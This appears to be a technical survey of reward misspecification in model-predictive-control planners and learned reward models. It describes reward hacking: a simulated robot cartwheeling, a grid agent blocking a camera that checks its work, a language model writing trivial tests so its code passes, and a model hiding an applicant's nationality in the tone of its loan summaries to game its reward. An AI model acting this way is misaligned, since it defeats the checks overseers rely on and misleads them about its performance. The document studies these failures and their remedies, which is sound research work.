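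In *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021) used automatic search to tune the settings of PETS, an MPC planner. The task was half-cheetah, in which a simulated robot should run forward as fast as possible. With some settings, the robot turned continuous cartwheels instead. Cartwheeling was much faster than running, and in some runs the speed grew until the simulator broke down. The five best agents from one tuning method averaged a return of about 50,000, whereas many runs without cartwheels ended at around 10,000.

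The tuning selected settings by the return they produced, so it optimised the return a second time, on top of the planner's own search. Cartwheels began as stumbles, which lowered the return at first. One tuning method went back to an earlier version of the agent whenever performance dropped sharply, and its agents learned to run fast but not to cartwheel.

*The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning* (Lambert, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a blog post by four of the paper's authors, describes the result as "non-intuitive, exploitative". The result counts as reward hacking only if the designers wanted a running gait and not just speed. The simulator was also flawed, because a bug allowed unlimited speed. The robot actually collected the high rewards in the simulator, so this was not model exploitation, and a more accurate dynamics model would not have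 steered the planner away from the behavior.

### Inspecting plans and editing the reward

Planning also gives people a chance to catch a bad reward. The planner predicts a whole trajectory before the robot moves, so the owner could look at route A, see that it would crush the flowers, and add a penalty. With a trained policy, the owner might notice the problem only after the robot had crossed the bed.

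Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MONA* that "patching", or correcting a reward in response to bad behaviour, works only if people recognise the bad behaviour, find a correction that does not break something else, can replace the agent, and do all this before serious harm occurs. A planner makes replacement easier because its reward can be changed without training a new policy.

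Recognising a bad plan can still be difficult. Williams and colleagues' model car replanned 40 times a second, too fast for a person to check every plan. A good plan can also look wrong. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo made a move against Lee Sedol that baffled top players, who later recognised it as brilliant. They could judge the move by whether it helped to win the game, because winning was the correct objective. When the reward is doubtful, a plan that strange might be a discovery or might exploit a flaw in the reward, and a person couldn't tell which from the planner's score.

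A reward that is easy to edit also encourages designers to adjust it by trial and error. All eight research teams that described their reward design to Knox and colleagues had worked this way. A reward tuned until the car behaves well in a few test conditions may still be wrong for other conditions and for plans nobody has seen.

### Choosing how far ahead to optimise

A planner with a longer horizon can find flaws in the reward that one with a shorter horizon misses. Farquhar and colleagues show this in a small grid world called Camera Dropbox, where the agent is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole. It earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 per step, and the episode ends when a camera sees a box enter the hole. The agent can cheat by blocking the camera's view with one box and then pushing both into the hole. If the intended solution took 10 steps, it would return 0.90, while a cheat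 that took 25 steps would return 1.75.

Agents that optimised over longer horizons were more likely to block the camera. The researchers used value iteration to calculate the best actions from the exact dynamics and reward, so neither a model error nor a weak search caused this behaviour.

However, shortening the horizon does not always make a planner safer. If the delivery robot plans only seven steps ahead without a terminal value, route A scores −1, including the full penalty of 5 for the flowers. Route B scores −7 because it has not yet reached the door, so the robot drives through the flowers even though its reward is correct.

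*Optimal Cost Design for Model Predictive Control* (2021) describes another case in which a correct objective leads to poor planning. A car is driving behind another that is equally likely to move into either of two lanes. The rear car should stay behind until the other driver chooses, then take the free lane. A standard MPC planner does not find this strategy because it does not account for its ability to replan later. The researchers therefore learned a substitute cost with a smaller penalty for being on the lane line and a larger one for departing from the target speed. Planning with this substitute reduced the true cost by 49%. An incorrect reward can compensate for a planner's limitations, but the researchers needed the true cost to find it and to check the result.

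### Leaving the long run to an overseer

Farquhar and colleagues propose to keep the optimisation short and let an overseer judge the longer-term effects. Their method, MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), chooses the action that maximises

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer gives this approval without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can therefore take actions for their long-term benefits, but only by following plans that make sense to the overseer.

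Suppose the delivery robot's owner judges each possible first move. The first step earns a reward of −1 on either route. The owner expects the rest of route A to be worth 10 − 5 − 5 = 0, including the flowers, and the rest of route B to be worth 10 − 7 = 3. The totals are −1 for A and 2 for B, so the robot starts along route B even though the written reward omits the flowers.

The method also has a version that optimises several steps and then adds the overseer's approval. This has the same form as MPC with a terminal value, except that the final term comes from the overseer's judgement instead of past rewards. With a horizon of six steps, route A reaches the door and scores 4 before the approval applies. Route B has scored −6 by then, and the owner values its last two steps at 10 − 2 = 8, for a total of 2. The robot therefore chooses route A and goes through the flowers again. An MPC planner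 would also need an approval score for the end of every candidate plan, which in practice would mean training a model to predict the owner's judgement.

In Camera Dropbox, one-step agents with accurate approval pushed a single box into the hole as intended. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agents needed a longer horizon to solve the task reliably. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons were long enough for good performance but too short for the agents to learn to block the camera.

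The other two experiments trained a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and involved no MPC planner. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward checked that the tests were correct but not that they were thorough. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write very simple tests, and its code passed them but did poorly on separate, high-quality tests. MONA used the same rewards but did not credit the test-writing step with the later reward for passing. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward, but its code did better on the separate tests.

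In the other experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text whether to grant the loan. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow matched it only 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, changing the nationality made little difference to the model's performance, and it scored about as well as it could without using nationality.

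MONA also rules out good strategies that the overseer does not understand. Farquhar and colleagues think it would be difficult, if not impossible, for MONA to find AlphaGo's famous move. They prove that if the approval equals the value of continuing with an expert's policy, the agent earns at least as much reward as the expert. If the expert's policy is optimal, the agent's is too, but an overseer who could supply this approval would already know the long-run value of every action. For the systems of early 2025, they recommended trying better monitoring before MONA.

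MONA does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. An agent still has an incentive to make an action look better to the overseer than it is. The method also does not rule out longer hacks entirely, because an agent may take the first step of one by accident if that step earns a high immediate reward.

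The approval must also be independent of actual outcomes. In a variation of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model read the summaries and made decisions, and the researchers based the approval on those decisions. The summaries again began to hint at nationality, because the hints led the copy to make decisions that earned more reward.

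## What happens when the planner searches against a learned reward

If nobody can write down the reward function, an engineer can train one on people's judgements. A person watches two short recordings of a robot and picks the better one. From many such comparisons, a network called a reward model learns to give preferred recordings a higher total reward. The planner can compute this learned reward at any imagined state and action, so it can search against it as it would against a written one.

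Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the learned returns of two recordings into the probability that a person prefers A to B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(\hat{J}_B - \hat{J}_A)}.$$

With learned returns of 4 and 2, the formula predicts that the person will choose A 88% of the time. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This constrains the reward only for behaviour that appears in the recordings. If the delivery robot stayed on the pavement in every recorded trip, the comparisons contain no direct information about flower beds, so the network's output there is a guess.

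### The question in language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied how hard one can optimise against a learned reward. Because human labels are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of human labellers and trained smaller reward models on its choices. They optimised a language model's answers against the smaller models. One of their methods was best-of-n, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest learned score.

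The learned score kept rising with more optimisation, but the large model's score rose and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised answers and the original ones. For best-of-n, the large model's score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with up to 1,000 answers, and it also predicted the results for 60,000. More comparisons gave better results and less over-optimisation, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

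*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains the rise and fall in true reward geometrically. Like the proof by Skalse and colleagues, it describes a policy by how often the policy takes each action in each state. At first, optimisation moves these counts in the direction that raises the learned reward fastest, which may also raise the true reward. Eventually the counts reach a limit, for instance because a count cannot fall below zero. Further optimisation has to move along that limit, and the new direction can lower the true reward.

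A robot planner differs from a language model in ways that could make the problem better or worse. It searches again at every step, each action takes it to a new state, and it often has only hundreds or thousands of labels.

### Changing only the reward

Bakshi and Bose measured the effect by replacing the true reward with a learned one and leaving the planner unchanged. The planner, MPPI, used 256 candidate plans of 20 steps each. It made them by adding noise to the plan of a cloned policy, a network trained to imitate recorded behaviour. The candidates ran in the simulator itself, so errors in a dynamics model could not cause the failures. The cloned policy was also the baseline, because searching is worthwhile only if it beats running that policy directly.

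They used 2,000 crowd-sourced comparisons for each of two simulated walkers, the half-cheetah and the hopper. The crowd's choices matched the true ranking on 73% of pairs for the half-cheetah and 64% for the hopper. For tasks with a simulated arm, a program supplied up to 2,000 synthetic labels with deliberate noise. The two researchers also labelled some arm recordings themselves, watching pairs of clips in random order with the option to answer "can't tell". When they chose a clip, they matched the true ranking about 97% of the time.

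The table gives the average true return. Gentle search used a temperature of $\lambda = 3$. Hard search used $\lambda = 0.01$, which puts nearly all the weight on the top-scored plan.

| | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy, no search | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| True reward, hard search | 980 | 396 | 1,090 | 1,090 | 1,139 |
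| Learned reward, gentle search | 480 | 468 | 707 | 851 | 950 |
| Learned reward, hard search | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |

On the half-cheetah, hard search with the true reward more than doubled the cloned policy's return of 412, but hard search with the learned reward lowered it to 262. The cloned policy's average is uncertain by 114 points, so that drop is weaker evidence than it looks. The drop from 480 with gentle search to 262 with hard search is well outside the margin of error.

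In the drawer task, the cloned policy opened the drawer in all 10 runs, while hard search against the reward model trained on human labels opened it in 0 of 20. Yet that reward model was the most accurate the researchers trained, with an accuracy of 0.97 on held-out comparisons. The arm pulled at the air about 10 centimetres short of the handle. With synthetic labels, it sometimes left its hand in a corner that the reward model rated highly but that never appeared in the labelled recordings.

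Human labels were not always worse than synthetic ones. On the plate-sliding task, hard search achieved a return of 1,066 with one person's 300 labels and 499 with synthetic labels for the same pairs. More labels did not always help either. With 2,000 synthetic labels, harder search raised the return on the drawer task from 899 to 948 but cut it on the plate task from 977 to 319.

On the hopper, the planner did worse than the cloned policy even with the true reward. Its return fell from 575 under gentle search to 396 under hard search, because the robot usually fell over before the episode ended and a 20-step plan is too short to account for that. With the learned reward, the return under hard search was only 40 points lower, so most of the hopper's loss relative to the cloned policy came from the short horizon.

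Searching against a learned reward helped on one task, opening a window. The return rose from 295 without search to between 375 and 392 with hard search, regardless of the number of labels. Search had no clear effect on another task, pressing a button.

### Learned dynamics and learned rewards compared

A physical robot has no perfect simulator, so Bakshi and Bose repeated part of the experiment with a learned dynamics model, an ensemble of five networks. This gives four combinations for the half-cheetah under hard search:

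| | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| True dynamics | 980 | 262 |
| Learned dynamics | 688 | 255 |

With the true reward, replacing the true dynamics with learned dynamics lowered the planner's return by 292 points, but the return was still far above the cloned policy's 412. Replacing the true reward with a learned one lowered the return by 718 points. With the learned reward, it made almost no difference whether the dynamics were true or learned. When both were learned, searching harder still lowered the return, from 377 to 255. On the drawer, the planner with learned dynamics returned 1,013 with the true reward, above the cloned policy's 898. With the learned reward, its return fell from 842 to 650 as the search got harder.

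The dynamics model learned from every recorded transition, each of which gives the full next state, whereas the reward model learned from at most a few thousand choices. This comparison therefore does not establish that rewards are generally harder to learn than dynamics. But the half-cheetah and drawer results do rule out the explanation that a good reward helps only if the simulator is perfect.

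A reward model that used camera images did worse still. Its held-out accuracy was 0.87, close to the 0.88 of the model that used the robot's state, but when the planner searched hard against the image-based model, the robot opened the drawer in only 1 of 10 runs.

### How much gain a search can guarantee

Bakshi and Bose also proved how badly a search can go wrong at a single planning step. Suppose plan $i$ has a true return $J_i$ and a learned return $\hat{J}_i = J_i + e_i$, where $e_i$ is the error.

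- The apparent gain is the weighted average of the learned returns minus their plain average. It measures how much better the chosen mixture of plans looks than the candidates as a whole.
- The error spread $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the errors $e_i$ across the candidates. An error that is the same for every plan does not count, since it cannot change which plan wins.
- The distance moved, $s$, measures how far the planner's weights are from treating all $N$ plans alike. If $w_i$ is $N$ times the weight of plan $i$, so that equal treatment means $w_i = 1$, then

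$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w_i - 1)^2}.$$

The apparent gain exceeds the true gain by the average of $(w_i - 1)(e_i - \bar{e})$, where $\bar{e}$ is the mean error. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product to the product of the two root-mean-square sizes, which here are $s$ and $\sigma$. Therefore

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \text{apparent gain} - \sigma s.$$

The right-hand side is the worst-case gain. The error spread alone cannot guarantee a larger gain, because the true gain is exactly this low when the errors are largest on the plans the planner favours most.

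For example, suppose the learned returns of 256 plans follow a normal distribution with a spread of 1, and the error spread is 0.5. If the planner averages the best half, each of those plans gets $w_i = 2$ and the others get 0, so the distance moved is 1. The best half averages about 0.8 above the mean, so the guaranteed gain is about 0.8 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.3. The single best plan scores about 2.8 above the mean, but choosing it means moving a distance of about 16, so the guaranteed gain is about 2.8 − 0.5 × 16 = −5.2.

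| Plans averaged | Apparent gain | Distance moved | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 256 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best 128 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Best 64 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Best 16 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Best 1 | 2.8 | 16.0 | −5.2 |

The last row is possible even with an error spread of only 0.5. A reward model that is exactly right about 255 plans and overrates the remaining one by 8 has that error spread, and a planner that takes the highest-scoring plan will choose the overrated one. Sampling more plans makes the guarantee worse. With 10,000 plans, the top score rises only to about 3.9, while the possible error on that plan rises to 50.

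The best guarantee comes from giving no weight to plans below a cutoff and weighting the others in proportion to how far they exceed it. In this example, that guarantees about 0.53. The rule is MPPI with a chi-squared penalty, $\lambda s^2/2$, in place of the KL penalty, and the best temperature satisfies $\lambda s = \sigma$. If the error spread is at least as large as the spread of the learned returns, no weighting guarantees any gain, and the planner should not search.

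Across 2,042 states, hard search gained more on average than the chi-squared rule in 10 of 13 settings, even when the rule was given the true error spread. But in its worst state in each setting, hard search lost between 1.6 and 8 standard deviations of plan return, while the rule never lost any. A robot that replans 150 or 200 times in an episode has many chances to reach such a state.

The guarantee also covers only the choice among plans at one state, not the states the chosen action leads to. On the plate task, choosing by the learned reward still improved the 20-step plans on average, but results over the whole episode got worse.

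Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) had already proved in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-N for language models gets worse once $N$ passes a threshold, and that a method based on the chi-squared penalty does not. Bakshi and Bose tightened the inequality behind that work and used it to derive a temperature that a planner can check from its own weights.

### Why held-out accuracy gives no warning

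Engineers usually test a reward model on comparisons held out from training. These come from the same recordings as the training data, and many are easy, such as choosing between a robot that opens the drawer and one that waves its arm. A planner instead uses the reward model to compare 256 slight variations on one plan. After acting, it repeats the process from a state that may not resemble any recording.

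Bakshi and Bose found that how well a reward model did on labelled data was unrelated to how well it scored the planner's candidates. The drawer reward model with 500 synthetic labels had a held-out accuracy of 0.88, but its scores for the planner's candidates had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true returns. The hopper's reward model had a correlation of only 0.08 for single steps in the labelled data, but 0.66 on the planner's candidates.

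The correlation on the candidates predicted how the true return would initially change. As in language models, the change in true return roughly followed $ad - bd^2$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the planner's weights and equal weights. The theory gives the initial slope as $a = \sqrt{2}\,\rho\,\sigma_J$, where $\rho$ is the correlation and $\sigma_J$ is the spread of true returns among the candidates. This prediction was within 6% of the measured slope in 11 of 13 settings. True return rose and then fell on the walkers, fell from the start on the drawer and plate tasks, and rose throughout on the window task. On the drawer task, the initial slope became positive at about 1,200 synthetic labels.

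The planner failed with human labels because the person could not judge the close pairs it needed. The person had marked 55 of the 300 pairs as "can't tell". When the researchers put all 300 pairs in their true order, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs, and it did equally well when they left out 55 pairs at random. When they left out the 55 undecided pairs instead, it never opened the drawer, even with every remaining pair in the correct order.

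The learned score is not a reliable check during operation either. On the drawer task with synthetic labels, the reward model's estimate of the executed episode rose sharply as the true return fell. With human labels, and on the plate task, it fell along with the true return. Bakshi and Bose interpret the first pattern as the planner reaching states the reward model overrates, and the second as the optimizer's curse, with the robot following plans that look good until it replans. They do not claim to have proven either explanation.

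*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found the same blind spot when training robot policies on rewards from camera images. A robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and the reward model Robometer scored its attempts. Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but most failures made little progress. When the failure was an attempt that opened the wrong drawer, the success scored higher only 54% of the time.

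Training on the Robometer reward raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and left the wrong-drawer rate nearly unchanged. Held-out accuracy and the success rate both looked good for Robometer, so an engineer who checked only those would have missed the increase in wrong-drawer openings. The effect carried over to a physical arm, which opened the wrong drawer in 24% of trials after training on Robometer and 10% after training on task completion.

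These experiments involved no planner, but with a KL penalty, the best policy weights each possible trajectory by the exponential of its reward, just as MPPI weights its candidates. Under weak optimisation, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average reward is higher than that of the outcomes it competes with. Before training, opening the wrong drawer scored 0.61 on average, opening the right one 0.64, and all attempts together 0.32, so both outcomes became more common at the expense of attempts that achieved little. Luo and colleagues applied this check to nine training set-ups, seven of them before training, and it was correct each time. The check requires someone to anticipate the wrong outcome and label it.

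### Where learned rewards have worked

Some planners do well with a learned reward. In *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences*, Krupa, El Hasnaouy and colleagues (2025) trained a cost function on pairwise comparisons for three masses connected by springs. Their planner minimised the learned cost exactly, which is the strongest possible search. With 20 comparisons, its true cost was 36% higher than that of a planner using the true cost function, but with 1,000 it was only 1.3% higher.

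Unlike in the robot tasks, the simulated preferences here followed a quadratic cost, and the learned cost was also quadratic, with only 24 parameters. A function with so few parameters cannot be accurate on the recorded trajectories and wildly wrong in a region they never visited, as a neural network can. Even so, held-out accuracy was an imperfect guide to the true cost. Increasing the number of comparisons from 60 to 100 raised accuracy from 94.8% to 95.0%, but the true cost rose from 11% to 23% above the best.

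Learned rewards also help some robots that do not simulate their plans. *RoboMonkey* (Kwok, Agia and colleagues, 2025) used a policy that turns camera images and an instruction into actions. At each step, the system generated 16 variations of the policy's action, and a learned verifier picked one. On a physical arm with unfamiliar tasks, this raised the success rate from 35% to 60%, while a verifier from earlier work lowered it from 35% to 30%. *DiVeR* (2026) reports a rise from 58.3% to 71.9% on another physical arm, also with 16 candidates.

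Differences in training data and number of candidates may explain why Bakshi and Bose found that the same kind of selection did harm at 16 candidates. With a verifier trained on 500 comparisons, their drawer return fell to 530, against 755 for a single unselected action. With 2,000 comparisons, selection beat a single action at every number of candidates. Kwok and colleagues used 20 million comparisons, which a program generated by checking which of two actions was closer to a human demonstrator's, and their success rate kept rising as they added more comparisons. They also kept the number of candidates small. Their graph of error falling steadily for up to 10,000 candidates assumes a perfect verifier, so it does not show that a learned one would remain reliable with that many.

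The number of labels should therefore set the search strength. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a formula for this and tested it on language models. With $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ on the KL divergence from the original model, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}.$$

Raising the divergence $K$ much beyond $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, adds no achievable gain and risks over-optimisation. For best-of-N, the divergence is about $\log N - 1$, so the number of candidates $N$ can grow roughly in proportion to $M$. The formula shows how the limit grows with $M$, but not its value for a particular robot.

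Bakshi and Bose's evidence has limits. All their tasks are simulated, their reward models are small, and most results average only 10 runs. The two researchers provided the human labels themselves, and only for two tasks. On the drawer and plate tasks, the cloned policy was already close to the best possible, so searching could improve it only slightly but could make it much worse. Search could work better for a robot with a poor starting policy and a large set of labels.

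### Cautious scoring, gentler search and better labels

Bakshi and Bose tried several remedies. The table gives the true returns, with standard hard search first and the cloned policy last.

| | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Drawer, synthetic labels | Drawer, human labels | Plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard hard search | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| Cautious ensemble | 295 | 374 | 801 | 261 | 406 |
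| Automatic temperature | 521 | 569 | 650 | 262 | 662 |
| Calibrated temperature | 357 | 539 | 840 | 852 | 959 |
| Cloned policy, no search | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |

The cautious ensemble consists of five reward models trained on the same labels. It scores each plan by the models' average reward minus one standard deviation, much as a pessimistic planner does with an ensemble of dynamics models. This worked on the drawer task with synthetic labels, where the planner reached unfamiliar states and the models disagreed. It hardly helped with human labels, because the models made the same mistakes. Their disagreement understated the true error spread by a factor of up to 2.8.

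The calibrated temperature is instead based on the reward model's error on the planner's own candidate plans. Someone ranks 100 pairs of these plans, and the engineer calculates the share $c$ that the reward model puts in the same order. If the returns are roughly normal, the correlation is $\hat{\rho} = \sin(\pi(c - \tfrac{1}{2}))$, and the error spread is $\sqrt{1 - \hat{\rho}^2}$ times the spread of the learned scores. With 60% agreement, the correlation is 0.31 and the error spread is 95% of the scores' spread, so the planner favors high-scoring plans only slightly. With 90% agreement, the figures are 0.95 and 31%, and it favors them much more strongly. At 50% or below, it gives every candidate the same weight.

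This was the safest remedy: the drawer ended up open and the plate in place in every run. But it avoided harm mostly by not searching. It did slightly worse than running the cloned policy directly on the drawer and plate tasks, and it beat that policy in only one of the five columns, the hopper. On the window task, where search helps, limiting the search lowered the return somewhat.

The result also depends on who ranks the pairs. The 100 pairs above came with their true order, which would not be available on a real robot. When one of the researchers ranked the pairs for a reward model trained on that same person's labels, the planner relied too heavily on the model and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other researcher's rankings, it hardly searched and succeeded in all 10. A person's rankings cannot reveal a mistake that the reward model learned from that person's labels.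 Ties made the problem worse because both researchers called about 70% of the pairs too close to judge and ranked only the easy ones. Correcting for the ties raised the first researcher's result to 10 successes in 10 runs.

Limiting the search also leaves the reward's errors in place. Luo and colleagues found that it only slowed the growth of wrong-drawer failures. Their remedy was to change how they computed the reward. After each simulated attempt, they reset every object the instruction did not mention to its starting position, rendered the images again, and scored those. Opening the wrong drawer then earned no reward, and the excess failures disappeared. The method requires a simulator during training and works for one known type of mistake.

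Of the remedies Bakshi and Bose tested, collecting labels on the planner's own behaviour helped most. They trained a reward model on 250 comparisons of recorded data, let the planner search against it, and used the other 250 comparisons on the resulting episodes. With hard search, the return on the drawer task was then 834 instead of 504. Adding the cautious ensemble raised the return to 975, and the drawer was open in all 10 runs. This beat the cloned policy and equalled the result of 2,000 comparisons of recorded data.

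Two other groups have used the same idea. El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences*, generated new comparisons with the controller they were training, and needed fewer than with random selection. Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, also gave the planner a bonus for uncertainty, which favoured plans that its reward models scored differently. On ten simulated arm tasks, success averaged 76.1% over the course of training, compared with 62.6% for a version without the bonus, although that version also chose its comparisons differently.

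Optimism, the opposite of the cautious ensemble's approach, is dangerous once labelling has stopped. When Bakshi and Bose gave a similar optimistic planner a fixed set of labels, it scored 68 on the plate task and never succeeded. Nabail and colleagues could let their planner try overrated plans because new comparisons then corrected the reward, and they switched to a trained policy once the labelling budget ran out. On a physical robot, this correction comes only after the robot has carried out the overrated plan.

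## Ways to obtain a reward before the plan is carried out

A person can judge a plan before the robot carries it out if the dynamics model can show what the plan would look like. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) presents a method based on this idea, called ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization).

1. A model learns from recorded transitions how the environment behaves and how likely any given trajectory is. The records contain no rewards.
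2. An optimiser searches this model for imagined trajectories that are worth asking about.
3. A person labels each step of these trajectories as good, unsafe or neutral.
4. An ensemble of four classifiers learns to predict the labels, and each label carries a fixed reward.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the person is satisfied with the reward model. An MPC planner then uses it with the same dynamics model.

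The optimiser in step 2 looks for four kinds of trajectory:

- Uncertain trajectories are those on which the classifiers disagree, so a label is likely to change the reward model.
- High-scoring trajectories let the person catch reward hacking before a planner does it. For the delivery robot, this would be a picture of route A crossing the flower bed.
- Low-scoring trajectories show whether the reward model has the right idea of danger, and they add examples of unsafe states, which are rare in ordinary data.
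- Novel trajectories differ from everything the person has labelled so far.

If $J(\tau)$ measures one of these properties for a trajectory $\tau$, the optimiser maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau),$$

where $p(\tau)$ is the trajectory's probability under the learned model. A large $\lambda$ keeps the pictures realistic. A small one allows stranger and possibly more informative ones, which a person may not be able to interpret.

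In the navigation test, an agent had to reach a goal in a square and avoid a trap. It always started training in the corner far from the trap, but started the final test in the opposite corner, close to the trap. Two comparison methods collected feedback only on trajectories the agent had carried out. None of these trajectories reached the trap, so the resulting reward models identified none of the unsafe states. In the final test, the agents using these methods ended up in the trap 75% of the time and never reached the goal. ReQueST collected feedback on imagined positions all over the square. Its reward model identified every unsafe state without the agent having visited one, and the agent stayed out of the trap.

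Early in training, the high-scoring questions clustered in a corner beyond the goal. In the training data, good states lay up and to the right of neutral ones, and the reward model extrapolated to even higher rewards further in that direction. Labelling those positions as neutral corrected the error before any planner could exploit it.

The test was easy for ReQueST. A program instead of a person supplied the labels, using the true reward. The researchers wrote the dynamics by hand instead of learning them, and each question showed a single jump from the start to another position. When the agent started in the same corner in training and testing, ReQueST did no better than the comparison methods. A car-racing game was harder because the dynamics model had to be learned from images, and ReQueST outperformed the comparison methods there too. Unrealistic trajectories were hard to understand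 in this game, so questions worked best when their trajectories followed the dynamics model exactly.

ReQueST also assumes that the categories and their rewards are known. In the racing game, the reward was 10 for a new patch of road and −1 for a step off the road. Reddy and colleagues chose these values so that the car would not drive too cautiously. Leaving the road for one step to reach one extra patch therefore raises the return by 9, but nobody asked the user whether that trade was acceptable. A single "unsafe" label would likewise give the delivery robot the same penalty for crushing a flower as for hitting a child.

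### Real people and a three-dimensional world

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried ReQueST with data from human contractors. The agent saw a simulated arena through a camera and had to collect three apples, one of them behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version the arena had no walls, so the agent could fall off the edge.

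Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena and avoiding the edge, which produced about 10 million frames for the dynamics model. Judging imagined behaviour took only 10 hours, 8 for a first round and 2 for a second, with one contractor in each round. The contractor watched a short clip and drew a curve with the mouse to show how good each moment was. The first round used 500 clips of random behaviour, and the second used 200 clips that the optimiser had chosen for their very high or very low predicted reward. Performance stopped improving after about 250 clips. The dynamics model needed far more human time than the reward model, but that time might be spread over several tasks, since the same dynamics model can be used with other rewards.

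The planner then sampled 128 random trajectories of 100 steps, carried out the first 50 actions of the best one, and planned again. It collected two of the three apples on average. An agent that moved at random collected one and fell off the edge in about half of its episodes. A model-free agent trained on the true reward collected all three, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer accidents during training than the model-free agent, and all of them were contractors' mistakes while recording data. Removing the recordings of falls did not significantly change how safely the final agent behaved.

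In another version of the arena, the model-free agent's reward depended on the distance between two blocks. That agent pushed the blocks apart and largely ignored the apples. Only the ReQueST agent, which computed its reward from predicted images, could do the task, though it still sometimes touched the blocks in the smaller arenas.

Rahtz and colleagues wrote part of the reward in these experiments by hand instead of learning it from the contractors' judgements. The contractors were told to draw a higher curve as the agent approached an apple, so the best plan under the learned reward was to walk up to an apple and stand there. The researchers therefore added a bonus of 100 when the predicted reward was high and then suddenly dropped, as it does when the agent eats an apple and the apple disappears. They also tried the three labels of the original method, which do not have this problem,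 but only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten. With so few examples, the agent ate barely one apple per episode.

Asking people about imagined behaviour works only if they can recognise danger. Rahtz and colleagues point out that a future AI system might tamper with its reward in ways nobody can recognise. Some dangers also give no warning. A robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, for example, is safe until it lets go, so there are few nearly unsafe states from which a reward model could learn to steer the robot away from danger.

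People also judge only the images that the dynamics model generates. If the model predicts that a delivery robot will roll through a closed glass door, the owner sees the robot arriving on time and labels the trip as good. If the images leave out the flowers in the robot's path, the owner cannot object to the robot crushing them. Asking the owner more questions does not help in either case, because the owner would still be judging inaccurate predictions.

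### Treating the written reward as evidence

ReQueST needs no written reward, but an engineer has often written one already. A planner can use it as evidence of what the engineer wants without taking it literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) assumes that designers write rewards that produce good behaviour in the situations they have in mind. The written reward is therefore evidence of what they want in those situations, but provides little evidence of what they want in others.

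They describe each trajectory by a list of features, such as its length and the number of flower squares it crosses. A reward function is a list of weights $w$, and a trajectory's return is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights. Let $\tilde{w}$ be the weights the designer wrote, $\tilde{M}$ the environment they had in mind, and $\tilde{\phi}$ the average features of the behaviour that $\tilde{w}$ produces there. By Bayes' rule, the probability that $w$ is the true reward is

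$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde{\phi})}{Z(w)}\, P(w).$$

The exponential is large if the written reward produces behaviour that is good according to $w$. $Z(w)$ sums the same quantity over every reward the designer could have written, so the fraction is the probability that someone who wanted $w$ would have written $\tilde{w}$. The number $\beta$ represents the designer's skill, and at $\beta = 0$ the written reward carries no information about $w$.

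Suppose the delivery robot's owner tested it in a yard without flowers. Before seeing the written reward, the robot considers it equally likely that crossing the flower bed reduces a route's value to the owner by 0 or 5. A reward with a flower penalty and one without would have led to the same behaviour in that yard, so the missing penalty doesn't change these probabilities. Route A is then worth 4 or −1, with an average of 1.5. Route B is worth 2, so the robot goes around. It would do so whenever the probability of a reduction of 5 was above 40%.

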